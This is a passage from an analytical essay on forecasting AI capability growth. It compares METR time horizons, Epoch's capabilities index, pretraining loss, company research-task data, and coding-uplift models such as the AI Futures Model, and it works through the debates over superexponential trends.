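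Figures that companies published in late 2026 allow a more direct test. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare their progress by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Researchers also express it as pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. In a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's losses but pointed out that the measure leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

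Figures from Kaplan's note in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) show that the omission is large. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), but their AECI scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent rate. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them, with a loss of 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game such a limit and that it would push them towards even more reinforcement learning.

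Perplexity is still somewhat useful as a measure of progress, though. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal perplexity, ECI rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

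The dates fit the explanation less well. If ECI growth really sped up in April 2024, the change came five months before the first reasoning model was released. Reinforcement learning may already have been improving ordinary models by then, or Epoch AI's date may be a few months too early.

A calculation shows why Kokotajlo expected this burst to be temporary. Suppose a company's training compute grows 5x a year and 1% of it goes to reinforcement learning. Raising that share to 10% within a year multiplies the compute for reinforcement learning by 50. Raising it from 10% to 50% the next year multiplies it by 25. After that the share can at most double, so compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

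For these reasons, *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to seven-month doublings. Even so, after two years of 3.5-month doublings, horizons would remain about ten times as long as they would have been at the older pace. If Ivanov's result held for the leading companies and all gains from sources other than pretraining stopped, ECI growth would fall from 14 points a year to about 7, close to its rate before the break.

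By November 2026 the ECI figures showed no such slowdown. Renewed improvement in pretraining may be part of the reason. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and a change in how its models split text into pieces may distort the older figures. But if the pattern is real, the straight line since 2024 combines two sources of progress, with pretraining taking over as the earlier source may have begun to fade.

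### Errors at the top of the scale

METR's estimates get less certain as models improve. The figures below for the first five models come from METR, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
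| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, which is 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. To find where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the model's estimated horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out a similar problem in an earlier version of the suite, which had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the models of the time, so one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

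Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and used estimates for the rest.

The time a task takes a human may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

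The best models crossed that easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1's reached about 40. So some of the fast growth in those years may come from the measurement scale rather than from better models. But the scale can't explain the break in the ECI, or why horizons kept growing quickly beyond 30 minutes, where each doubling takes more improvement.

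### Disputes over the tasks, the people and the 50% mark

Even a precise time horizon might be a poor guide to useful work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are artificial. A computer scores them, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the agent doesn't have to deal with other people or a changing environment. METR listed these differences itself and rated its tasks for "messiness". In the original results, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the tasks' average rating was 3.2 out of 16 and the highest was no more than 8, while writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15.

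METR accepts much of this. It says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *Notes* describe a comparison from March 2026 in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed a well-known benchmark's tests.

Witkin also criticises the human completion times. The original suite took 97 of its tasks from the HCAST collection, and METR had 286 successful human attempts at them, or about three per task. It recruited people mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks rewarded slow work, though he acknowledges that METR also paid bonuses for finishing quickly. He also objects that some models may have seen the answers. Of the 35 groups of HCAST tasks he identified in the suite, 11 had public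 solutions and another 10 had public tasks.

METR says its recorded task times are probably longer than an expert who already knows the project would need. It compares its participants to new hires or freelancers, who have little background knowledge of the work. This affects forecasts of when AI will be able to do a particular job, but it needn't affect the growth rate. If every recorded time were too long by a factor of five, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same.

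The growth rate would be wrong only if the error in METR's task times were larger for long tasks than for short ones. Suppose the times were accurate for short tasks but double the true length for the longest. Over two years, one of the measured doublings would be due to this error, and a true doubling time of 160 days would appear to be 131 days. An error of that size is possible because most of the long tasks have only estimated times.

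The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success threshold ignores unreliability, which he regards as the main weakness of current AI. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so.

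How much the threshold matters to a forecast depends on k. If k is 1, Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours at 50% becomes 4 hours at 80% and only about 10 minutes at 99%. If k stays the same from model to model, all three horizons double equally fast, and a stricter threshold only delays the date when models reach a given horizon. At 131 days per doubling, the delay relative to the 50% threshold is about nine months for 80% and about 2.4 years for 99%. But if k falls as models improve, the stricter horizons grow more slowly. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* thought this was already happening, because the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its older, slower trend after o3 while the 50% horizon had not.

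### Success on real research tasks

Data from inside AI companies avoid the problem of artificial tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported how often AI agents succeeded at tasks that its researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and how long it would have taken a person, and OpenAI left out cases with unclear outcomes. According to figures OpenAI updated in November, success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

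Naam argued that same month that such data contradict the best-known forecasts. He calculated that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after adjusting for impossible requests and faulty tools. For Google, he got about nine minutes. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether its horizon grew.

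We can roughly check his argument using OpenAI's published percentages. The next table is based on a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two bands of task length, with each band placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

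This agrees with Naam at the 80% level, where the horizon is very short and grew by only about a third in seven months. At the 50% level, though, the doubling time is close to METR's 131 days, or 4.3 months. The two results differ because k fell from 1.0 to about 0.7, which means task length predicted the agent's success less well. The 80% figures are also less reliable, since they come from extending the curve far below the shortest tasks used to fit it.

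k is probably low partly because success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. Some short requests also fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If 15% of requests were bound to fail, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The 80% horizon can then nearly stop growing even while the agent gets much better at long tasks.

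Part of the difference in level comes from how people estimate task length. METR's times are for someone new to the project, and by one estimate that Naam cites, a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for this would still leave a gap of a factor of three or four.

The company data also have weaknesses. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices change as the agents improve. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that this may explain part of the rise in success. If researchers now assign harder tasks, the data could instead understate the improvement. In the six months before September's report, people also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

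METR's November tests suggest that models still have difficulty with tasks that call for judgement and that a computer can't easily score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reported. Reinforcement learning probably caused the 2024 speed-up, but it is harder to apply to tasks like these, so it may have improved performance on them less.

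### How steady, and how precisely?

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that we can call AI progress steady or accelerating only if we measure it on a scale where each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. No measure of AI ability has this property. The objection applies to ECI points, and Fithian's result shows the same problem in time horizons. Forecasters can still predict the scores themselves, but a straight line in those scores can't show that the underlying ability grows steadily.

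Among the scores, ECI comes closest to steady growth. It rose at one nearly constant rate from 2022 to early 2024 and at another, about 14 points a year, from late 2024 to November 2026. It is also fairly precise. Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4, and an error of that size equals two to four months of progress.

Time horizon has a longer record, but its growth rate is less certain. A seven-month doubling time fits 2019 to early 2025 as a whole, but that average smooths over a change of pace in 2024, and a doubling time nearer four months fits the years since 2023 better. Estimates of a model's horizon are usually uncertain by one doubling either way, and by much more once the horizon reaches several hours.

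Pretraining loss at OpenAI has improved unevenly, staying almost level for years and then falling quickly. The published figures for success on real research tasks cover less than a year, and their growth rate depends on whether the forecaster requires 50% or 80% success.

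## Why might the length of tasks AI can finish curve upward by itself?

Reinforcement learning probably explains why time horizons began to grow faster in 2024, but that kind of boost can run out. Some forecasters expect a more lasting acceleration, even if AI never speeds up AI research. They point out that time horizon compares AI with people, so an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an unlimited horizon.

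### From ten-year tasks to 160-year tasks

In March 2025, responding to METR's first paper on time horizons, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AI must at some point jump from very long tasks to tasks of any length, which an exponential curve never does. He imagined an AI that almost always succeeds at tasks that take a professional ten years. On an exponential trend, it would need four more doublings, and perhaps two more years, before it could do 160-year tasks, which he found implausible. METR's paper had also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have an infinite horizon, and METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) calls this a good argument for eventual superexponential growth.

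Part of the argument is true by definition. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* classifies AI systems by the length of task at which they beat human experts. On that scale, an AI that beats experts at everything has an infinite rating. But METR's test measures only whether an AI completes a task, so METR's horizons could in principle grow smoothly forever. Kokotajlo accepted this during the same discussion and relied instead on a second argument, about skills.

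If an AI can only do tasks up to a certain length, it must lack some skill that only longer tasks require. Kokotajlo thinks that as tasks get longer, they require fewer new skills. Suppose an AI needs 40 new skills to get from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, 20 more to reach ten hours and 10 more to reach 100 hours. If it gains 20 skills a year, the first step takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months.

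Eli Lifland gives a related reason in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, which helps with only some tasks. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take getting better at planning, dividing up the work and recognising mistakes. A long project uses these skills repeatedly, so a small improvement in them helps at many steps.

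### When an agent catches more of its mistakes

A simple model of failure shows how this could happen. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need. If the failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of getting through t hours is e^(−λt). This chance falls to 50% at about 0.69/λ hours, the agent's 50% horizon, so an agent that averages one fatal mistake every ten hours has a horizon of 6.9 hours. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

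If the agent notices and repairs a share q of its otherwise fatal mistakes, the failure rate drops from λ to λ(1 − q), and the horizon grows by a factor of 1/(1 − q).

| Share of mistakes caught | Horizon multiplied by | 50% horizon if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 6.9 hours |
| 50% | 2 | 14 hours |
| 80% | 5 | 35 hours |
| 90% | 10 | 69 hours |
| 95% | 20 | 139 hours |
| 99% | 100 | 693 hours |
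| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Steady gains in catching mistakes would produce accelerating gains in horizon. Raising q, the share of mistakes caught, from 0% to 50% doubles the horizon, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%. If q started at zero and rose by 10 percentage points every year, the horizon would grow by 11% in the first year and 25% in the sixth, double in the ninth and become infinite in the tenth.

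However, horizons may not accelerate this way, because q might not rise steadily. The last few mistakes may be the hardest to catch. If the agent instead halved the share it missed each year, q would go from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, and the horizon would double every year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Kokotajlo has a toy model with the same mathematics, which he discussed in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog. An AI starts a task ahead of a human because it knows more, but then makes progress more slowly. If its lead is D, the human progresses at rate h and the AI at rate a, the human catches up after D/(h − a). This equals D/h multiplied by 1/(1 − a/h), so the AI's relative speed a/h corresponds to q. An AI that progresses at 90% of the human rate stays ahead ten times as long as one that makes no progress after the start, and at 100% the human never catches up. Constant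 rates are a simplification, but Kokotajlo says the conclusion is much the same if both rates fall over time.

Ord later withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepted Gus Hamilton's analysis that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. Hamilton's formula for the chance of getting through t hours is e^(−(λt)^s), where s = 1 means a constant failure rate and a lower s means a falling one. He estimated s at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. People would therefore do better than agents with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

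With this correction, catching mistakes can lengthen the horizon more. If s is 0.6 and the agent catches 90% of mistakes at every stage, the horizon grows by a factor of 10^(1/0.6), or about 46, rather than 10. But the failure rate may only appear to fall because the test suite mixes easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant rate, in which case the factor is still 10.

Hamilton's results also bear on whether the acceleration has started. As models have improved, s has barely changed, and nearly all the progress has come from a lower failure rate throughout the task. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said that if his theory is right, success should eventually decline less steeply as tasks get longer, but that this didn't seem to be happening yet. In OpenAI's figures for real research tasks, the decline did become less steep between March and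 October 2026, but seven months of data on a changing set of tasks is weak evidence.

### Can a real system have an unlimited horizon?

The reader who discussed the toy model with Kokotajlo objected that any AI is a finite system, so its horizon might pass 1,000 years and then 10,000 but would never become infinite. Chess programs are far better than any grandmaster, but they still can't solve infinitely long puzzles.

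*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* gives a more precise version. If an agent has some fixed chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step, its chance of success approaches zero as the number of steps grows. In the table above, this means q never reaches 100%. If q levelled off at 99%, the horizon would grow a hundredfold, but the acceleration would be temporary, because any further growth would require the agent to make fewer mistakes in the first place.

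Lifland replies that the objection is based on tasks' intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps, while METR measures tasks by how long successful humans take. On METR's scale, an AI has an infinite horizon if it can do everything humans can do, often enough and efficiently enough, even if it can't solve every possible problem. The AI Futures Project requires the AI to be as fast as a typical human at the company and to use no more than a proportionate share of the computing power.

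To test this, he imagines human programmers sped up 100 times. They can make 100 attempts in the time an ordinary programmer needs for one. If each attempt has at least a 2% chance of success and they can recognise a correct result, at least one attempt succeeds 87% of the time, which is above the 80% threshold the group uses. But the horizon is infinite only if the chance per attempt stays near 2% or higher no matter how long the task gets, which the critics doubt. Lifland thinks a finite horizon is less likely but still a real possibility.

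Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, its growth could stay close to exponential until AI was almost better than people at everything, and only then accelerate. Lifland thinks such a sudden change is unlikely and expects a gradual bend. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* adds that the argument partly assumes its conclusion. If superintelligence requires an infinite horizon and exponential growth can't produce one, perhaps growth will accelerate, or perhaps superintelligence isn't achievable on the current path. The essay leans towards the second possibility but still treats acceleration as plausible for other reasons.

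### Do long tasks need different skills?

The skills argument doesn't depend on infinity, so it is more useful for forecasting. But it assumes that, for an AI, long tasks mostly take the same skills as shorter ones. This is roughly true for people, since employers use a week-long work trial to choose someone for a job that lasts years. But AI systems can already pass many work trials for jobs they can't do, as the same essay points out. titotal, the physicist who criticised the *AI 2027* forecast, thinks further increases in task length may even get harder to achieve. A beginner can finish many week-long jobs by following tutorials, but a year-long job takes experience, and models have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from.

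Over the range METR has measured, tenfold increases in task length haven't clearly become easier for models as tasks get longer. Fithian's reanalysis found that going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder for them than going from 3 minutes to 30. This neither supports nor refutes Lifland's view, since he expects such increases to become substantially easier only for tasks of weeks or months.

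An AI might also complete long tasks by splitting them into short ones. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that a coordinating agent could split most projects into eight-hour pieces, so that horizons for well-specified work would suddenly become unlimited. An agent that succeeds at half of its eight-hour tasks would finish five in a row only 3% of the time. But if it could check each piece perfectly and retry the failures, it would finish all five in about ten attempts on average, and it could continue this way for a year. So the suggestion works only where the agent can divide up the project well and recognise bad work. Projects at AI companies may suit this approach because, according to *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?*, the pace of the field probably keeps most of them under a year. Horizons could then accelerate sooner for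 AI research than for other work.

It is also unclear whether agents fail at long tasks because there are more steps or because some of the steps are harder. Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, suggests treating a task as if it were as hard as its hardest step. Suppose a task's difficulty is the highest of N random draws, where N is proportional to its length, and the AI's skill is the highest of M draws from the same distribution. The AI succeeds if the highest of all M + N draws is one of its own, which has probability M/(M + N). This is METR's success curve with k equal to 1.

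In Hilton's model, skill behaves like a chess player's Elo rating, and each doubling of the horizon takes about 120 more points. If skill rises by the same number of points each year, the horizon grows exponentially at every length. Hamilton found that a curve of METR's type fits the data slightly better than his own. The current data therefore can't rule out a model in which the horizon's growth rate never rises by itself.

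### What would a three-year horizon mean?

It isn't clear what METR would be measuring at the lengths where Lifland expects the bend. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR says it can't tell which from its task suite, because none of the tasks includes repeated interaction with a person.

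METR also counts only the times of people who succeed. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but calling it a seven-year task would be misleading because generations of mathematicians had failed at it. Daniel Filan, who presents AXRP, gives the example of tasks that only one person in 10,000 can do in an hour. An AI that succeeds at 30% of them has a 50% horizon of under an hour on those tasks, even though it is much better at them than almost everyone. An AI could therefore be better than people at very long tasks, where most human attempts fail, and still have a finite horizon.

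### titotal's critique and the reply

titotal's critique of June 2025 was aimed at the particular curve in *AI 2027*'s timelines forecast. The forecasters had given a probability of 40–45% to the shrinking-doublings curve, and they had treated its 10% rate as certain. titotal objected that this number largely determined the result and that the forecast gave little reason for it.

The forecasters said companies had begun releasing models sooner after training, and they took this as a sign of hidden acceleration. titotal showed that it was evidence against acceleration, because a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is, and the forecasters dropped the argument. They had also mentioned infinite horizons, while admitting that METR's definition might never produce one.

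titotal also objected that the curve reaches infinity on the same date however low the starting horizon is. The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the curve ties the speed of doubling to ability. For example, suppose the horizon is 15 minutes, the next doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time. The curve reaches infinity after 50 months. A one-millisecond horizon is about 20 doublings further back on the same curve, where a doubling takes about 40 months, so infinity is more than 33 years away. This answers the objection, but it also means that the forecast depends on knowing where on the curve AI is today.

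The group conceded more about the code, which had miscalculated how much AI speeds up research between the start, where the group put the speedup at 1.1 times, and superhuman coding, where it put it at 8.5 times. Halfway between, the code gave 3.06, but Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1.87. Extended back before the start, the faulty version implied that AI had once slowed research down. Fixing this alone delayed Lifland's median for superhuman coding by about nine months. With all the corrections suggested by titotal, another critic and the group, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029.

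With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matched past time horizons much better and the exponential one matched them worse. The group called this luck, because it hadn't tested the fit before publishing. It agreed that its reasoning about the curve had been underdeveloped, but decided it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

### Why the past data don't decide it

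Hilton thinks it is unreasonable to give more than 5% to a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. The AI Futures Project replied that it mostly agreed with him about the historical evidence, but that its case for acceleration rests on the conceptual arguments.

This defence is consistent, but it makes the claim hard to test, because *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that a range of curves fit the data. Small technical choices can also change how much the trend bends. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, while older models changed less. This correction makes the curve less steep at the recent end, where forecasters look for acceleration.

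### One number for the size of the bend

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the *AI 2027* forecast, expresses the idea as a "doubling difficulty growth factor", d. Each doubling of the horizon needs d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before. Growth is exponential if d is 1, superexponential if it is lower and subexponential if it is higher. The model measures difficulty in effective compute rather than calendar time to separate this acceleration from any caused by faster research.

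The table takes the first doubling as 1 unit. Ten doublings would extend a two-hour horizon to about a working year.

| d | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | never |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9.6 | 100 |
| 0.92 | 0.47 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

At 0.99, the first ten doublings take nearly as much effective compute as they would on an exponential curve. At 0.7, they take almost all the effective compute needed to reach an infinite horizon.

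The model's median for d is 0.92. To choose it, Lifland first estimated how hard doublings would be at various task lengths, and only then checked which value of d his estimates implied. He also gave some weight to past data, which don't fit well with a value as low as 0.7. His estimates didn't match the formula well, because it makes doublings easier from the start and he expects most of the effect to come later. He couldn't find a better formula that was equally simple. He now puts about 90% on d being below 1, and he calls the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations. METR says there is little data on d, although plausible values can move the Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

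### How much of the bend comes from the unit

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that time horizon will curve upward, because it is defined relative to people, while ECI will stay linear in the logarithm of effective compute.

Chess illustrates what can happen when AI ability is measured in human time. Suppose researchers had measured chess programs by how long a grandmaster would need to think about each move to beat them. The figure would have risen for decades, then become infinite once no amount of thinking was enough to win. At that point people could no longer be used as the standard of comparison, but the programs' Elo ratings would show no jump.

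According to Lewis, a model's time horizon is roughly an exponential function of its total score on METR's tasks, so equal gains in score add more hours the higher the score already is. If hours measured ability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (5.3 hours) to Opus 4.6 (12 hours) would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined.

The choice of d also has to be considered together with the horizon a forecaster requires for the Automated Coder. Lifland's estimate was about 125 years of human work, or 250,000 working hours, which is about 18 doublings from a one-hour horizon. With d at 0.92, those 18 doublings take as much effective compute as 9.7 doublings on an exponential curve, which would reach about 830 hours, or five months of work. A forecaster who uses the exponential curve and requires five months of work will therefore predict the same date as one who uses Lifland's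 curve and requires 125 years, because both expect automating coding to take the same increase in effective compute. Kokotajlo accepts the first approach as reasonable, and users can apply it in the model by setting d to 1 and lowering the requirement.

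## How does automating coding turn a steady trend into an accelerating one?

The AI Futures Project gave more weight to coding uplift in its August 2026 update because forecasts based on time horizon depend heavily on the assumed curve. Its forecasters are much less uncertain about how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than about the time horizon it would have. Uplift also fits the default of steady growth better. Under simple assumptions, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially for as long as effective compute does, and the trend accelerates only when AI gets close to doing all of a company's coding.

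### The arithmetic of partial automation

Computer engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. The same rule applies to a programmer's week. If AI takes over a share f of the coding work at negligible cost, people still have to do the remaining 1 − f, so the project takes 1 − f as long as before:

uplift = 1/(1 − f)

Suppose a project takes 40 hours of human work. If AI takes over 20 of those hours, the programmer finishes twice as fast, an uplift of 2. Uplift rises to 4 when AI takes over 30 hours, 10 at 36 hours and 20 at 38 hours. Automating the two hours between 36 and 38 doubles the programmer's speed, just as automating the first 20 did.

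Subtracting 1 from uplift gives f/(1 − f), the ratio of the work AI does to the work people still do. This ratio is near zero when AI barely helps, 1 when it does half the work, and 19 when it does 95%, so it can grow exponentially from a very small start.

The share f is a share of work, measured by how long people would need to do it, and it can differ a lot from the share of code that AI writes. The Decoder reported that by mid-2026 Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code. An f of 0.9 would give an uplift of 10, but the median estimate in a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff was 4, which corresponds to an f of 0.75. People still have to decide what the code should do, check it and fix it.

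### Why growth is exponential at first

The AI Futures Model relates f to AI ability with a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute. So does a simpler model that Thomas Kwa describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa chose this curve partly because it is the simplest way to turn any number into a share between 0 and 1. It also matches his intuition that once AI does more than half the work, each further step in ability should automate a constant fraction of what remains.

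Let x measure ability on this logarithmic scale, with x = 0 where AI does half the work. Then

f = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so uplift − 1 = f/(1 − f) = e^x

The variable x equals v × ln(E/E₀), where E is effective compute, E₀ is the effective compute at which AI does half the work, and v is how readily greater ability turns into automation. Uplift minus 1 is therefore (E/E₀)^v. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, uplift minus 1 also grows by a constant factor.

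Kwa assumes that going from 50% to 73% automation, which is one unit of x, takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. In his model, software efficiency initially grows 5x a year and compute 2.6x, so effective compute grows 13x a year. At that rate, uplift minus 1 would double every 5 to 14 months. His model covers all AI research work, though, and coding may be easier to automate than the rest.

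### A ceiling just above 100%

In the AI Futures Model, the logistic curve levels off above 1, at 1.05 by default. Nobody can automate 105% of anything. The point of the setting is that the curve crosses 100% at some finite level of ability instead of approaching it forever. With a ceiling of c, the formula becomes

uplift − 1 = c × e^x / (1 − (c − 1) × e^x)

If c is 1, the denominator is always 1 and growth is exponential. If c is 1.05, the denominator is 1 − 0.05e^x. It stays close to 1 while AI does little of the work and falls to zero when e^x reaches 20, at x just under 3. The table gives uplift minus 1 for these two ceilings and for a ceiling of 0.95, where humans always do some of the work.

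| x | Ceiling 0.95 | Ceiling 1 | Ceiling 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 12.3 |
| 2.5 | 7.2 | 12.2 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 20.1 | no finite value |

As x goes from 2 to 3, the human share of the work falls from 12% to 5% if the ceiling is 1, and from 8% to zero if the ceiling is 1.05. Uplift shoots up in the second case because calculating it means dividing by the human share as it approaches zero. If effective compute grows steadily, x rises at a constant rate, so uplift accelerates here even if research doesn't speed up. In the full model, automation also makes effective compute grow faster, so uplift accelerates even more.

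This simplified illustration treats AI labour as free and instant, so uplift becomes infinite when people have nothing left to do. In the full model, AI is only somewhat faster than people at a task it has just learned and speeds up later, so uplift stays finite. In the median case, uplift is 32x when the Automated Coder arrives.

Unlike Kwa's model, the full model also lets extra work of one kind make up slightly for a shortage of another. With its default setting and free AI labour, uplift would be 1/(1 − f)^1.5. Automating half the work would then give 2.8x instead of 2x, and automating 90% would give 32x instead of 10x. This substitution adds a mild acceleration even with a ceiling of 1.

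### Kokotajlo's three numbers

The AI Futures Project's simplest forecast leaves out the ceiling and has three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates for them were 2x for today's uplift, 5 months for the doubling time of uplift minus 1, and 20x for the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives.

He based the 2x on several conflicting sources. METR's most recent trial suggested 1.04x to 1.2x, and he treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. Anthropic's staff reported 4x, and Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, which probably implies a higher figure for coding alone.

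The doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4x with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But Mythos Preview was well above the long-run AECI trend. At the trend rate, the same rise would have taken about a year, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt think the true figure is longer. He also lowered the target from the full model's 32x to 20x, because the model leaves out the possibility of using AI for tasks that it does less efficiently than people.

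Going from 2x to 20x means that uplift minus 1 grows from 1 to 19. That is about 4.25 doublings, which take 21 months and end in May 2028. Kokotajlo's published median was half a year earlier, but it rests mainly on the full model, in which growth accelerates. In general, the forecast is

months = doubling time × log₂((target − 1)/(uplift today − 1))

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months |
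|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 2.7 | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 4.2 | 42 |
| Automated Coder arrives at 10x | 3.2 | 16 |
| Automated Coder arrives at 32x | 5.0 | 25 |

The forecast is directly proportional to the doubling time. Errors in the other two inputs matter less, because a twofold error in uplift minus 1 shifts the date by only one doubling time. But errors can add up. Combining the three inputs in the table that favour an early date gives less than six months, while the three that favour a late date give six years.

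The next table puts the 1.05 ceiling back in to show how sharp the turn would be. It keeps Kokotajlo's starting point of 2x and a 5-month doubling time, and assumes that effective compute grows steadily.

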